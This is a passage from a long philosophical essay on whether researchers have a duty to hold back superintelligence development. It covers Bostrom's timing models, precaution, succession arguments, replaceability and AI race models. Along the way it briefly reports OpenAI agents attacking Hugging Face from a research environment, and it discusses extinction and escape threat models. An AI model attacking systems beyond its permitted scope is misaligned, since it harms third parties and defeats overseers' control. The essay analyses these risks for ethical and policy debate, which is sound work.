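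A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the model, found a similar result, and caught an error in one of the paper's tables. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for people who care only about themselves is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000.

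Some people reject impersonal counting because it can make everyone alive today seem insignificant. Another commenter called this "a ghastly moral stance". The objection is a good reason not to let the interests of trillions of imaginary people override everything else, but it doesn't show that future people should have no weight. In Dana's case, giving them a very small weight is enough.

Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the risk worth taking for economic growth falls towards zero. But in one version of the model, where AI brings unlimited income and halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would enjoy longer lives too. That result assumes people must take the risk now or never get the benefits. If they can wait, later generations can have the longer lives without today's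 risk, which removes most of the reason to accept it.

### What people want

Häggström doubts that people want what Bostrom's models maximise. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most people to find the question crazy rather than name a percentage. He also cares about future generations, a preference that has no weight in the models. Someone could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would thank the developers afterwards, but he calls this paternalism and rejects it when it involves a high risk of killing everyone.

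The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thought the surgery analogy had turned into a case where a planner decides on the operation and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that patients still make the final decision and that analysing the options can help them. He agreed that people's concern for their children favours waiting, but added that their concern for their ageing parents favours hurrying.

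The answer about patients works well for real surgery, but a launch would also impose its risks on everyone who had refused. Häggström favours collective consent and suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree. He finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention consent.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, thought the whole approach misdescribed ordinary values. He imagined telling politicians that everyone would become infertile but live happily until they died, and was confident that almost all of them would be horrified. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on protecting future generations, and that they burden those generations with large debts. Another commenter cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked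 in the simplest way.

People's behaviour suggests that they care much less about strangers in future centuries than about themselves and their families. But they may still care somewhat, and the person-affecting calculation works only if the weight given to those strangers is almost exactly zero.

### Responsibility for the argument itself

Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for his choice of what to publish first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out the view that favours speed and leaves the view that favours caution for later. Häggström worries that policymakers will use the results as permission to rush, and that misaligned AI might arrive before Bostrom publishes the other half. The worry is plausible, because Bostrom admits in his forum introduction to the paper that the other half "might never get done".

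Bostrom answered similar complaints from Habryka by pointing out that he had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective. He said philosophers routinely study one view at a time, and that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible overall view. He also admitted that people would plausibly quote the paper without its qualifications, but said that staying "on message" wasn't his strength.

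That admission makes the misuse foreseeable, and Heather Douglas argues that scientists have to consider the consequences they can foresee. It doesn't follow that Bostrom should have kept quiet. Delay would do real harm, first to people who are ill or old and have few other advocates in this debate. But he could have done more to prevent the misuse. He says early in the paper that he takes a person-affecting view, yet his conclusion states flatly that the right analogy is surgery. He could easily have added "if only people alive today count" there.

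### Who gains and who loses

The terminally ill have reasons to want an early launch, and Bostrom expects the old and the poor to favour one too, because they have less to lose than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner. Jones's work partly supports him, since extra income is worth more to people who have little of it.

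Bostrom disagrees with the objection that the young should come first because people who have reached 70 have already had a full life. He thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If people value life this much when old and ill, they would presumably value it at least as much with their youth restored.

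The argument from the worst off works only if the worst off receive the benefits, and the models assume that everyone does. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that life extension might go only to about 3,000 billionaires. If each of them gained 1,360 years, average life expectancy worldwide would rise by less than five hours, but everyone would still face the full risk of extinction. This case is extreme, but expensive treatments often reach poor countries late.

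Other commenters worried about outcomes worse than death. A small group that controlled an obedient superintelligence might hold absolute power over everyone else, and a very long life under such rulers could be miserable. Bostrom leaves this possibility out of his models by assuming that life after a successful launch is always worth living.

Dana's break-even calculation also assumes that everyone benefits, because it counts all 62 million deaths a year as preventable. If the treatments reached only seven in ten of the people who needed them, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused.

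## Whether scientific progress should be left unconstrained

Weighing AI's risks against its benefits is useful only if someone is allowed to act on the result. Many scientists, investors and philosophers think nobody should hold back a science or technology because of what it might lead to. Some of their arguments, if sound, would show that researchers have no duty to hold back. Others would show that the duty is weaker than it looks, or only that governments shouldn't enforce it. A person can think it wrong to carry out an experiment without thinking the law should forbid it.

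### Freedom of inquiry

J. Robert Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin" by building the atomic bomb. His former teacher Percy Bridgman disagreed, telling *Time* in 1948, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) explains his reasoning. Bridgman thought that understanding nature requires the full use of the mind, so "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". He feared that if society made scientists answer for the consequences of their discoveries, they would lose the freedom that makes science possible.

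Heather Douglas, who denies that scientists are exempt from charges of recklessness, identifies two arguments for leaving science unconstrained. The bolder is that discovery is worth any harm it causes, and the more modest is that responsibility for consequences would burden science too heavily, given its value. She rejects both, citing the first atomic test. The physicists had to ask whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, if only because no one would have survived to learn from the test if it had.

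Bridgman's conduct supports her view. In 1946 he wrote to Hans Bethe about the coming bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, worried that the argument that the ocean wouldn't explode might be weak. He wanted scientists to do everything in their power to rule out the danger, because the public might suppress science altogether if it later learned that they had taken such a chance. That worried him more than an explosion that "would not very much affect a world of dead men". He had also volunteered for war work, and for Oppenheimer's project he measured how uranium behaves under extreme pressure. Jalloh concludes that Bridgman accepted responsibilities that scientists take on freely but objected to those that others impose on them.

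In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defends scientific freedom for its results. He compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle, which helpers finish fastest if they work in sight of one another and each looks for the next piece that fits. If a manager directed every move, the group would work no faster than one person. Polanyi also argues that a manager could not steer science towards useful results, because nobody can predict them. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he writes. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell for a technical use of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later.

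This argument is a much stronger defense of Einstein than of Dana, because Einstein couldn't have foreseen the bomb in 1905, while Dana's employer is trying to build what Dana fears. Polanyi also expressly set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories, and frontier AI companies are industrial laboratories. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks Polanyi's warning about economic influence on science is the most relevant part of his work today. That warning applies to companies that decide what hundreds of AI researchers work on.

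The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues for limits on research in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He imagines research showing that anyone who cooks the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish can set off an explosion far bigger than the one at Hiroshima. Even people who think science is morally neutral would probably agree that the researcher should stop, but they would add that such cases are very rare and that the consequences of most research are unpredictable. Kitcher accepts that some research is pure in this morally neutral sense, but he thinks scientists may ignore the practical uses of their work only if they can justify doing so, which they can't when dangerous uses ought to be obvious.

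His main example is research into whether some races or one sex are naturally less able. He argues that the evidence is usually inconclusive, that people read it as confirming old prejudices, and that the people this harms are already badly off. He concludes that scientists should leave such questions alone. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) disputes some of these premises, but the cooking example doesn't depend on them.

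Kitcher opposes a legal ban even on research that he thinks is wrong to pursue. He argues that people would assume the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth, and the prejudice that the research encourages would grow. This argument doesn't apply well to AI, because a limit on training large models wouldn't hide any fact about the world.

Learning something also differs from building it. A chemist can work out the structure of a poison without poisoning anybody. In AI the two are harder to separate, because researchers usually find out what a larger model can do by training one, which leaves them with a working system. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an experiment. Freedom of inquiry is therefore a strong defence of theory, studies of existing models and publishing evidence of danger, but a weak defence of training a system that might escape.

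Bridgman's bolder argument would have freed Dana from any duty if it had worked. His case still gives governments a good reason not to decide which questions scientists may ask, but that does not change Dana's personal duty.

### The record of technology

People have often predicted disaster from new technology, but restraint has also harmed people. Progress that never happens is as real a loss as an accident, although nobody sees it. The futurist Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) as an alternative to the precautionary principle, the rule that grave possible harm justifies restraint even before anyone has proved it. More thinks that following this rule in the past would have denied people chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and asks them to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harm. Econlib (2007) treats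 this as an application of opportunity cost, the value of whatever a choice makes people give up.

The investor Marc Andreessen goes much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He endorses accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technology. The effective accelerationism movement had been promoting a similar programme online since 2022. His best example of a harmful precaution is civilian nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back. He has a point. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels, so building more reactors would probably have saved many more lives.

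Still, the record is less one-sided than More and Andreessen suggest. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and found only four clear ones. Many of the others were real dangers or remained unsettled. In 1974, chemists correctly warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and an international agreement to phase the gases out worked.

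Even a perfect record would say little about extinction. People learned from exploding boilers and crashing aircraft because most of them survived to make improvements. An error that kills everyone leaves no survivors to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that no technology has ever ended humanity, however dangerous some of them were. Ignoring that problem doesn't help much. Suppose that a hundred major technologies had each carried a 3 percent risk of extinction. The chance of surviving them all would be

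0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

which is low but hardly miraculous. A hundred successes therefore can't show that the next technology carries a risk well below 3 percent, let alone the three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly demanded of the atomic bomb. A technology that could outwit its makers is also a poor match for the earlier hundred.

More's own rules allow restrictions when a possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and they give extra weight to irreversible harm. Dana's 10 percent meets those conditions. But the rules also give priority to known threats over hypothetical ones and immediate threats over distant ones, so a sceptic could use them to argue against restrictions.

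Others with a proactionary outlook are less cautious. In a 2015 essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller complained that Nick Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller thought AI was much more likely to wipe out a large part of humanity than all of it, though even a partial loss would be a catastrophe.

Andreessen dismisses the danger by declaring that people "will always be the masters of technology", but that is the point in dispute, and he gives no argument for it. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports that his list of harmful ideas includes "risk management" and "tech ethics" as well as existential risk. Yet risk management is a large part of why people are willing to board aircraft. He also equates delaying a cure with murder, but by that reasoning, rushing out a system that kills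 everyone would be murder too.

If Andreessen were right, Dana would have a duty to continue. Under More's principle, Dana would have a weaker duty, to hold back only when there is good evidence of danger. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objects to a later essay in which More seemed to offer only a choice between stopping AI and rushing to get its benefits. Developers can also build some kinds of AI quickly and others slowly or not at all.

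### Whether precaution forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the more fundamental objection that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. If possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both releasing a new drug, which may have side effects, and keeping it off the market, because patients may die without it. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid both building superintelligence and banning it, since a ban might deprive people of cures.

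Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people look at some of the risks and overlook others. For example, they fear losses more than they value equal gains, and dramatic accidents come to mind more easily than slow, ordinary deaths. Many who invoke the principle against AI mention only one side of the risks.

The objection doesn't apply to weaker versions of the principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments can follow this and still count the harm the measures themselves do.

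Sunstein also proposes a narrower rule for catastrophes. When the worst outcomes are extremely bad and nobody can assign probabilities to them, it may make sense to choose the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein considers it a terrible guide to ordinary regulation, because it would keep people at home to avoid being hit by a bus. He also worries about using it when it would cost a great deal or rule out some enormous benefit, which he calls a "miracle". Superintelligence might be a catastrophe or a miracle, so his rule doesn't easily settle whether to ban it.

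If extinction is the worst result of both building superintelligence and waiting, maximin gives no reason to prefer either, and we have to estimate probabilities again. Humanity could perish while it waits, perhaps from an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence would have stopped, even though the worst result of waiting seems to be only that people go on dying of the usual causes. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that speakers in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed the existential risk of *not* building AI.

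Those estimates favour delay in Dana's case. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over a century, or roughly 0.03 percent a year. If superintelligence would remove that danger completely, a year's delay would add 0.03 percentage points of risk. Dana expects the same year to remove half a point, about 15 times as much. Both figures are guesses, but one would have to be very wrong to reverse the result.

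Therefore, if Sunstein's criticism is right, researchers would still have all their duties, but they couldn't treat "better safe than sorry" as an argument and would have to weigh the downsides of restraint.

### AI as normal technology

A different challenge comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea to plan around. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society but expect this to take a long time, because a better model has no effect on the world until someone builds a product with it and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and machines. Hospitals and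 banks will be slower still because mistakes there can do serious harm and they are closely regulated. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that the transformation will unfold "over decades".

On this view, intelligence alone gives a system little power. Its power comes from the tools and authority people grant it, and people can limit both. Companies can audit a system, monitor it, give it access only to what it needs and install mechanisms that shut it down when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare society to withstand and recover from accidents, a strategy they call resilience. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because those developers would gain great power and a single failure among them could affect everyone. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic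 interventions would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology".

The forecast has held up in one respect. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, is otherwise critical but concedes that people who expect the labour market to be recognisable in 2035 are probably closer to right than wrong. But AI's abilities have grown much faster than society has adapted. The research group METR measures the length of task, in skilled human working hours, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cited METR's finding that this length was doubling every seven months. By November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and the best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

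In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that some readers had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. They reasonably argued that if one product can change someone's forecast, the evidence behind that forecast can't have been very reliable. They would presumably say the same to someone alarmed by one impressive model. But METR's trend covers many models, and it has sped up.

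Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a research environment, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to trust them. AI companies can use their own systems for AI research without waiting for other industries, and recursive self-improvement would need only this kind of adoption, inside a handful of companies. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation, which are central to AI research.

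Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with people who fear extinction. In late 2025 they wrote a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. The remaining question is whether such systems are coming. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan himself has described future systems to which chief executives could hand over most big decisions, a technology that sounds much less normal than electricity.

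Governments should build resilience against cyberattacks, fraud and most accidents whatever they think about extinction, but resilience can't help with a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. Restraint would waste money and delay some benefits if AI is a normal technology, while relying on resilience could be fatal if it isn't. Dana would need to be very confident that AI is normal to ignore that difference, and progress in 2026 makes such confidence hard to justify.

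If Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is right, Dana's estimate is far too high, and Dana has only the ordinary duties of an engineer working on a powerful product. Their policy argument is more limited. Jotwell points out that they oppose only overly aggressive safety laws, such as a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, and that their reasoning doesn't extend to laws against present harms.

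### AI as humanity's successor

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that human extinction would be terrible. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, is less sure. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. He has described the change as a step in the history of the universe, from evolved beings to designed ones. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in 2025, he said that people can regard the machines as their offspring and take pride in them, or regard them as strangers and be horrified. One of the founding texts of effective accelerationism similarly says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

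The best argument for this view is that biology has no obvious moral importance. If a machine could love, discover things and enjoy its existence, its life might matter as much as a human one. Someone who would mourn human extinction mainly because it would prevent future art, knowledge and happiness should then mourn it less if machines would have all three.

An AI that succeeded humanity would replace only part of what extinction destroys. The 8.2 billion people alive today would still die, and a worthy successor would not compensate them for being killed. Parents usually hope that their children will outlive them, but they don't consent to being killed by them. Sutton's view therefore weakens the impersonal case for caution but not the person-affecting one.

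Dana's figures show by how much. Even if a successful launch would end all deaths, a year's delay breaks even once Dana counts 3 billion future people. Now let *q* be the probability that an AI which wiped out humanity would go on to create a future just as good as the one it destroyed. The number of future people Dana has to count becomes

3 billion ÷ (1 − *q*)

At *q* = 90 percent, this is 30 billion people, or about 230 years of births at the current rate. Anyone who cares about the long-term future probably cares about at least that many people. The impersonal reason for delay could disappear only if we were nearly certain that the successors would be worthy.

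Such confidence has little basis. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, and if they can't, a universe full of them might contain no happiness. A system that killed everyone against its makers' wishes would also be an odd choice of successor, since it would have replaced humanity by being powerful rather than good. If Klotz is right that general intelligence endangers whoever has it, artificial successors might also destroy themselves. He argues that people who create a new kind of intelligent being are responsible for making sure it can flourish. A belief in succession would then give Dana an additional duty, because the successors' welfare would depend on work like Dana's.

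If worthy successors are possible, people could create them later, after understanding consciousness better and agreeing to share the world with them. Sutton would say that succession is inevitable, but that is a claim about whether restraint can work. Even if his moral argument succeeded, Dana would have less reason to worry about future generations but would still owe protection to living people.

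### Who gains from restraint

Some opponents of restraint object mainly to the people who propose it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the US government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford safety tests and lawyers more easily than a new one.

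Financial self-interest doesn't explain the warnings well. Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was already talking publicly about getting AI developers to cooperate on safety. Independent researchers are worried too. In Grace's 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers, 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority. Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the pioneers of modern AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That doesn't make him wrong, but it shows that people can have a financial interest in reassuring the public as well as in alarming it.

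Sincere people can still support a self-serving law. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists out of conviction and bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. Legislators should therefore judge Amodei's plan by its likely effects. They could, for example, exempt small developers and give the power to approve models to people with no stake in any AI company.

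The worry about concentrated power also counts against leaving research unconstrained. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that the first company or country to build superintelligence could gain a permanent military and economic lead. If that is right, an unrestrained race could concentrate far more power than any licensing scheme would.

The charge of regulatory capture is a reason to oppose badly designed laws, or perhaps to distrust any law that the largest companies help to write. It does not affect Dana's personal duty, because a frontier company does not benefit when a skilled researcher refuses to do dangerous work there.

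## Whether it matters that others would build it anyway

A company that loses a skilled researcher can often hire another, which gives Dana a popular reason to stay. Geoffrey Hinton called it "the normal excuse". Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. If Dana stops, someone else will do the same work just as quickly and no less carefully.
2. The danger will therefore be the same whether or not Dana stops.
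3. Nobody has a duty to give up work if giving it up would change nothing.
4. So Dana has no duty to stop.

Employees, companies and governments make different versions of this argument. An employee expects an equally able colleague to take over. A company usually claims that its rivals are less careful, so its withdrawal would make matters worse. A government fears that a hostile country would build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. The employee's claim can conflict with the company's, because if it is vital that careful people build AI, a careful researcher isn't easy to replace.

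### Harm that would happen anyway

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise do it. Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. Against that claim, he imagines 100 bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each says he has harmed no one because nobody would notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. By this reasoning, an AI researcher is responsible for a share of any harm they contribute to, even if thousands of others also contribute.

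The argument is harder to answer when the researcher really would be replaced. If only consequences count, refusing achieves little unless it encourages others to refuse. Another view is that people shouldn't take part in wrongdoing, whatever difference they make. Glover linked this idea to Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, "but not through me". He was wary of it because a person who quits on principle, and makes way for someone more reckless, may be putting personal purity ahead of other people's lives.

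Derek Parfit offers a middle position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they murdered him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. This reasoning applies well to a company whose researchers all say that their colleagues would carry on without them, but less well if applicants could replace the entire staff, because then even a mass resignation might not prevent the harm.

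In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when many crews dropped their bombs on a city that was already burning. No single crew could have saved Dresden by staying at home. Kutz still holds the crews accountable, because they intentionally took part in the raid. On this view, being replaceable is no excuse. But the argument counts against Dana only if it is wrong for the industry to build superintelligence.

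Glover's reply about the beans rests on consequences, Parfit's rests on the consequences of the whole group's acts, and Kutz's rests on participation.

Large organisations make all this harder to apply. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that nobody seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where large teams write software. At a frontier company, one person discovers a training method, another runs it, a third reports on safety and an executive approves the release, and each can blame the others. But people don't become less responsible by sharing responsibility. If ten people push an occupied car off a cliff, each is fully guilty of murder.

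### What replaceability does to Dana's sums

Suppose that Dana's work would bring superintelligence forward by one day if nobody could replace Dana. On Dana's estimate, launching a year earlier adds half a percentage point of extinction risk, or 41 million expected deaths. One day adds

41 million ÷ 365 ≈ 112,000 expected deaths

If a successful launch would end all deaths, the earlier date also saves people who would have died on the extra day of waiting:

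0.9 × 62 million ÷ 365 ≈ 153,000 lives

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do a person's work if that person did not. If Dana is 90 percent replaceable, her departure would delay the industry by a tenth of a day, so both figures fall to a tenth of their original values.

| Replaceability | Expected deaths added | Lives saved if AI ends all deaths | Lives saved if AI ends half of deaths |
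| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 112,000 | 153,000 | 76,000 |
| 90% | 11,200 | 15,300 | 7,600 |
| 99% | 1,120 | 1,530 | 760 |

Replaceability reduces the effect of a researcher's work, but it doesn't eliminate that effect or make harmful work good. If AI would end only half of all deaths, Dana's work at 90 percent replaceability causes a net loss of about 3,600 lives. An engineer whose shortcut would probably kill 3,600 people couldn't defend it by saying that an irreplaceable engineer would have killed 36,000. Replaceability also reduces the researcher's contribution to the benefits by the same proportion, so a researcher who takes credit for future cures can't deny responsibility for a share of the danger.

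It is hard to say how replaceable frontier researchers are. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and companies don't offer that much to people they could easily replace. But AI may be making individual researchers less important. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

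A replacement might also do the work differently. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who fear that if they stop, "less conscientious people" will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Even a slight difference in care could matter more than a day's delay. The 112,000 expected deaths are equivalent to about 0.0014 percentage points of extinction risk, so Dana could offset them by reducing the risk from the final system by that much. This is a serious argument for staying, but nobody could measure such a small effect, and Dana has an interest in believing it exists.

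### Why developers race towards something they fear

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition erodes safety. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The model also includes how much each team minds losing, called enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

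If two teams know each other's skill, the leader will choose

safety = lead in skill ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took any more care, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the winning AI has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. Halving the enmity raises the chance to 40 percent. Extra teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information, because teams that discover they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners.

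Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks why the prospect of a catastrophe that would hit everyone doesn't stop the race. Take some invented numbers. An AI system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the first developer to launch one wins a prize worth 100, launching costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 2,000. A developer can then expect

launching first: (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 2,000) − 10 = −120

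letting a rival launch: −(0.1 × 2,000) = −200

Launching carries a large expected loss, but the result is still 80 better than letting the rival launch. If the harm from a catastrophe were 4,000 instead, launching would yield −320 and letting the rival launch would yield −400, so the gap would still be 80. The harm cancels out because both developers suffer it whoever launches. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which developers launch despite expecting a loss, and finds that this range grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

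The result depends mainly on the winner taking nearly everything and on the race already being under way, so that a developer that waits can expect its rival to launch. If the rival would also wait, neither developer loses anything, and a payoff of 0 is much better than −120. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, published by the RAND Corporation, has this feature. In their model, developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. The same payoffs can therefore produce either a race or a truce, depending on what each side expects of the other, so the belief that others will build it anyway is partly self-fulfilling.

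Tan also predicts that accidents short of extinction won't stop the race, because the reward for winning will remain. The evidence so far is mixed. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Amodei gave the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, Amodei's company, gave up trying to build more powerful systems.

### The company that thinks it is safer

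A company that thinks its AI is safer than its rivals' has another reason to hurry. Suppose it gives its own AI a 90 percent chance of being safe, but a rival's only 85 percent. The expected loss if the rival launches is now 300 instead of 200, so the advantage of launching first rises from 80 to 180. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". Unlike the ordinary profit motive, it increases with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to race.

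Häggström recounts that DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI later led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each attempt to make the race safer added another competitor. Every one of these companies may believe it is the safest, but at most one of them can be right.

Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its strategy as a "calculated bet". Anthropic's reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Amodei defends the bet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract talented people and force others to copy them. When recruits choose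 Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. By Dana's figures, a company that brings superintelligence forward by a year adds half a percentage point of risk, so its good example has to remove at least half a point to avoid increasing the risk overall.

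There is some evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's example. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Amodei notes that a White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. But much of his case rests on his own account of what happened behind the scenes, and he has an obvious interest in it. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Benton thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. The political scientist David Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about.

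Even sincere and competent companies face the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides for the rest. Suppose that an AI system is in fact too dangerous to launch, and that each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is

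1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If a launch required a majority of the five, the chance would be under 1 percent. Real developers share evidence and incentives, so they would often make the same mistake, and a majority vote would help less. But a company that wants to go ahead while its peers hold back should suspect that it has underestimated the danger.

### The country that fears another country

The best-known case for a national race comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, and he wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. He argued that a long lead would also help with safety, because the United States could use part of it for alignment work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice*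 partly supports him, since in its model a bigger lead lets the winner take more care. Amodei likewise says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race isn't in any country's interest, because it would leave less time for safety research and make nuclear war more likely. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, which is one of the conditions for Tan's result. They think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could secure most of the benefits of winning at much less risk.

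The political scientist Matthew Rendall develops the case with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of AI. They object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China wouldn't attack before America finished, and that America would spend its lead on safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

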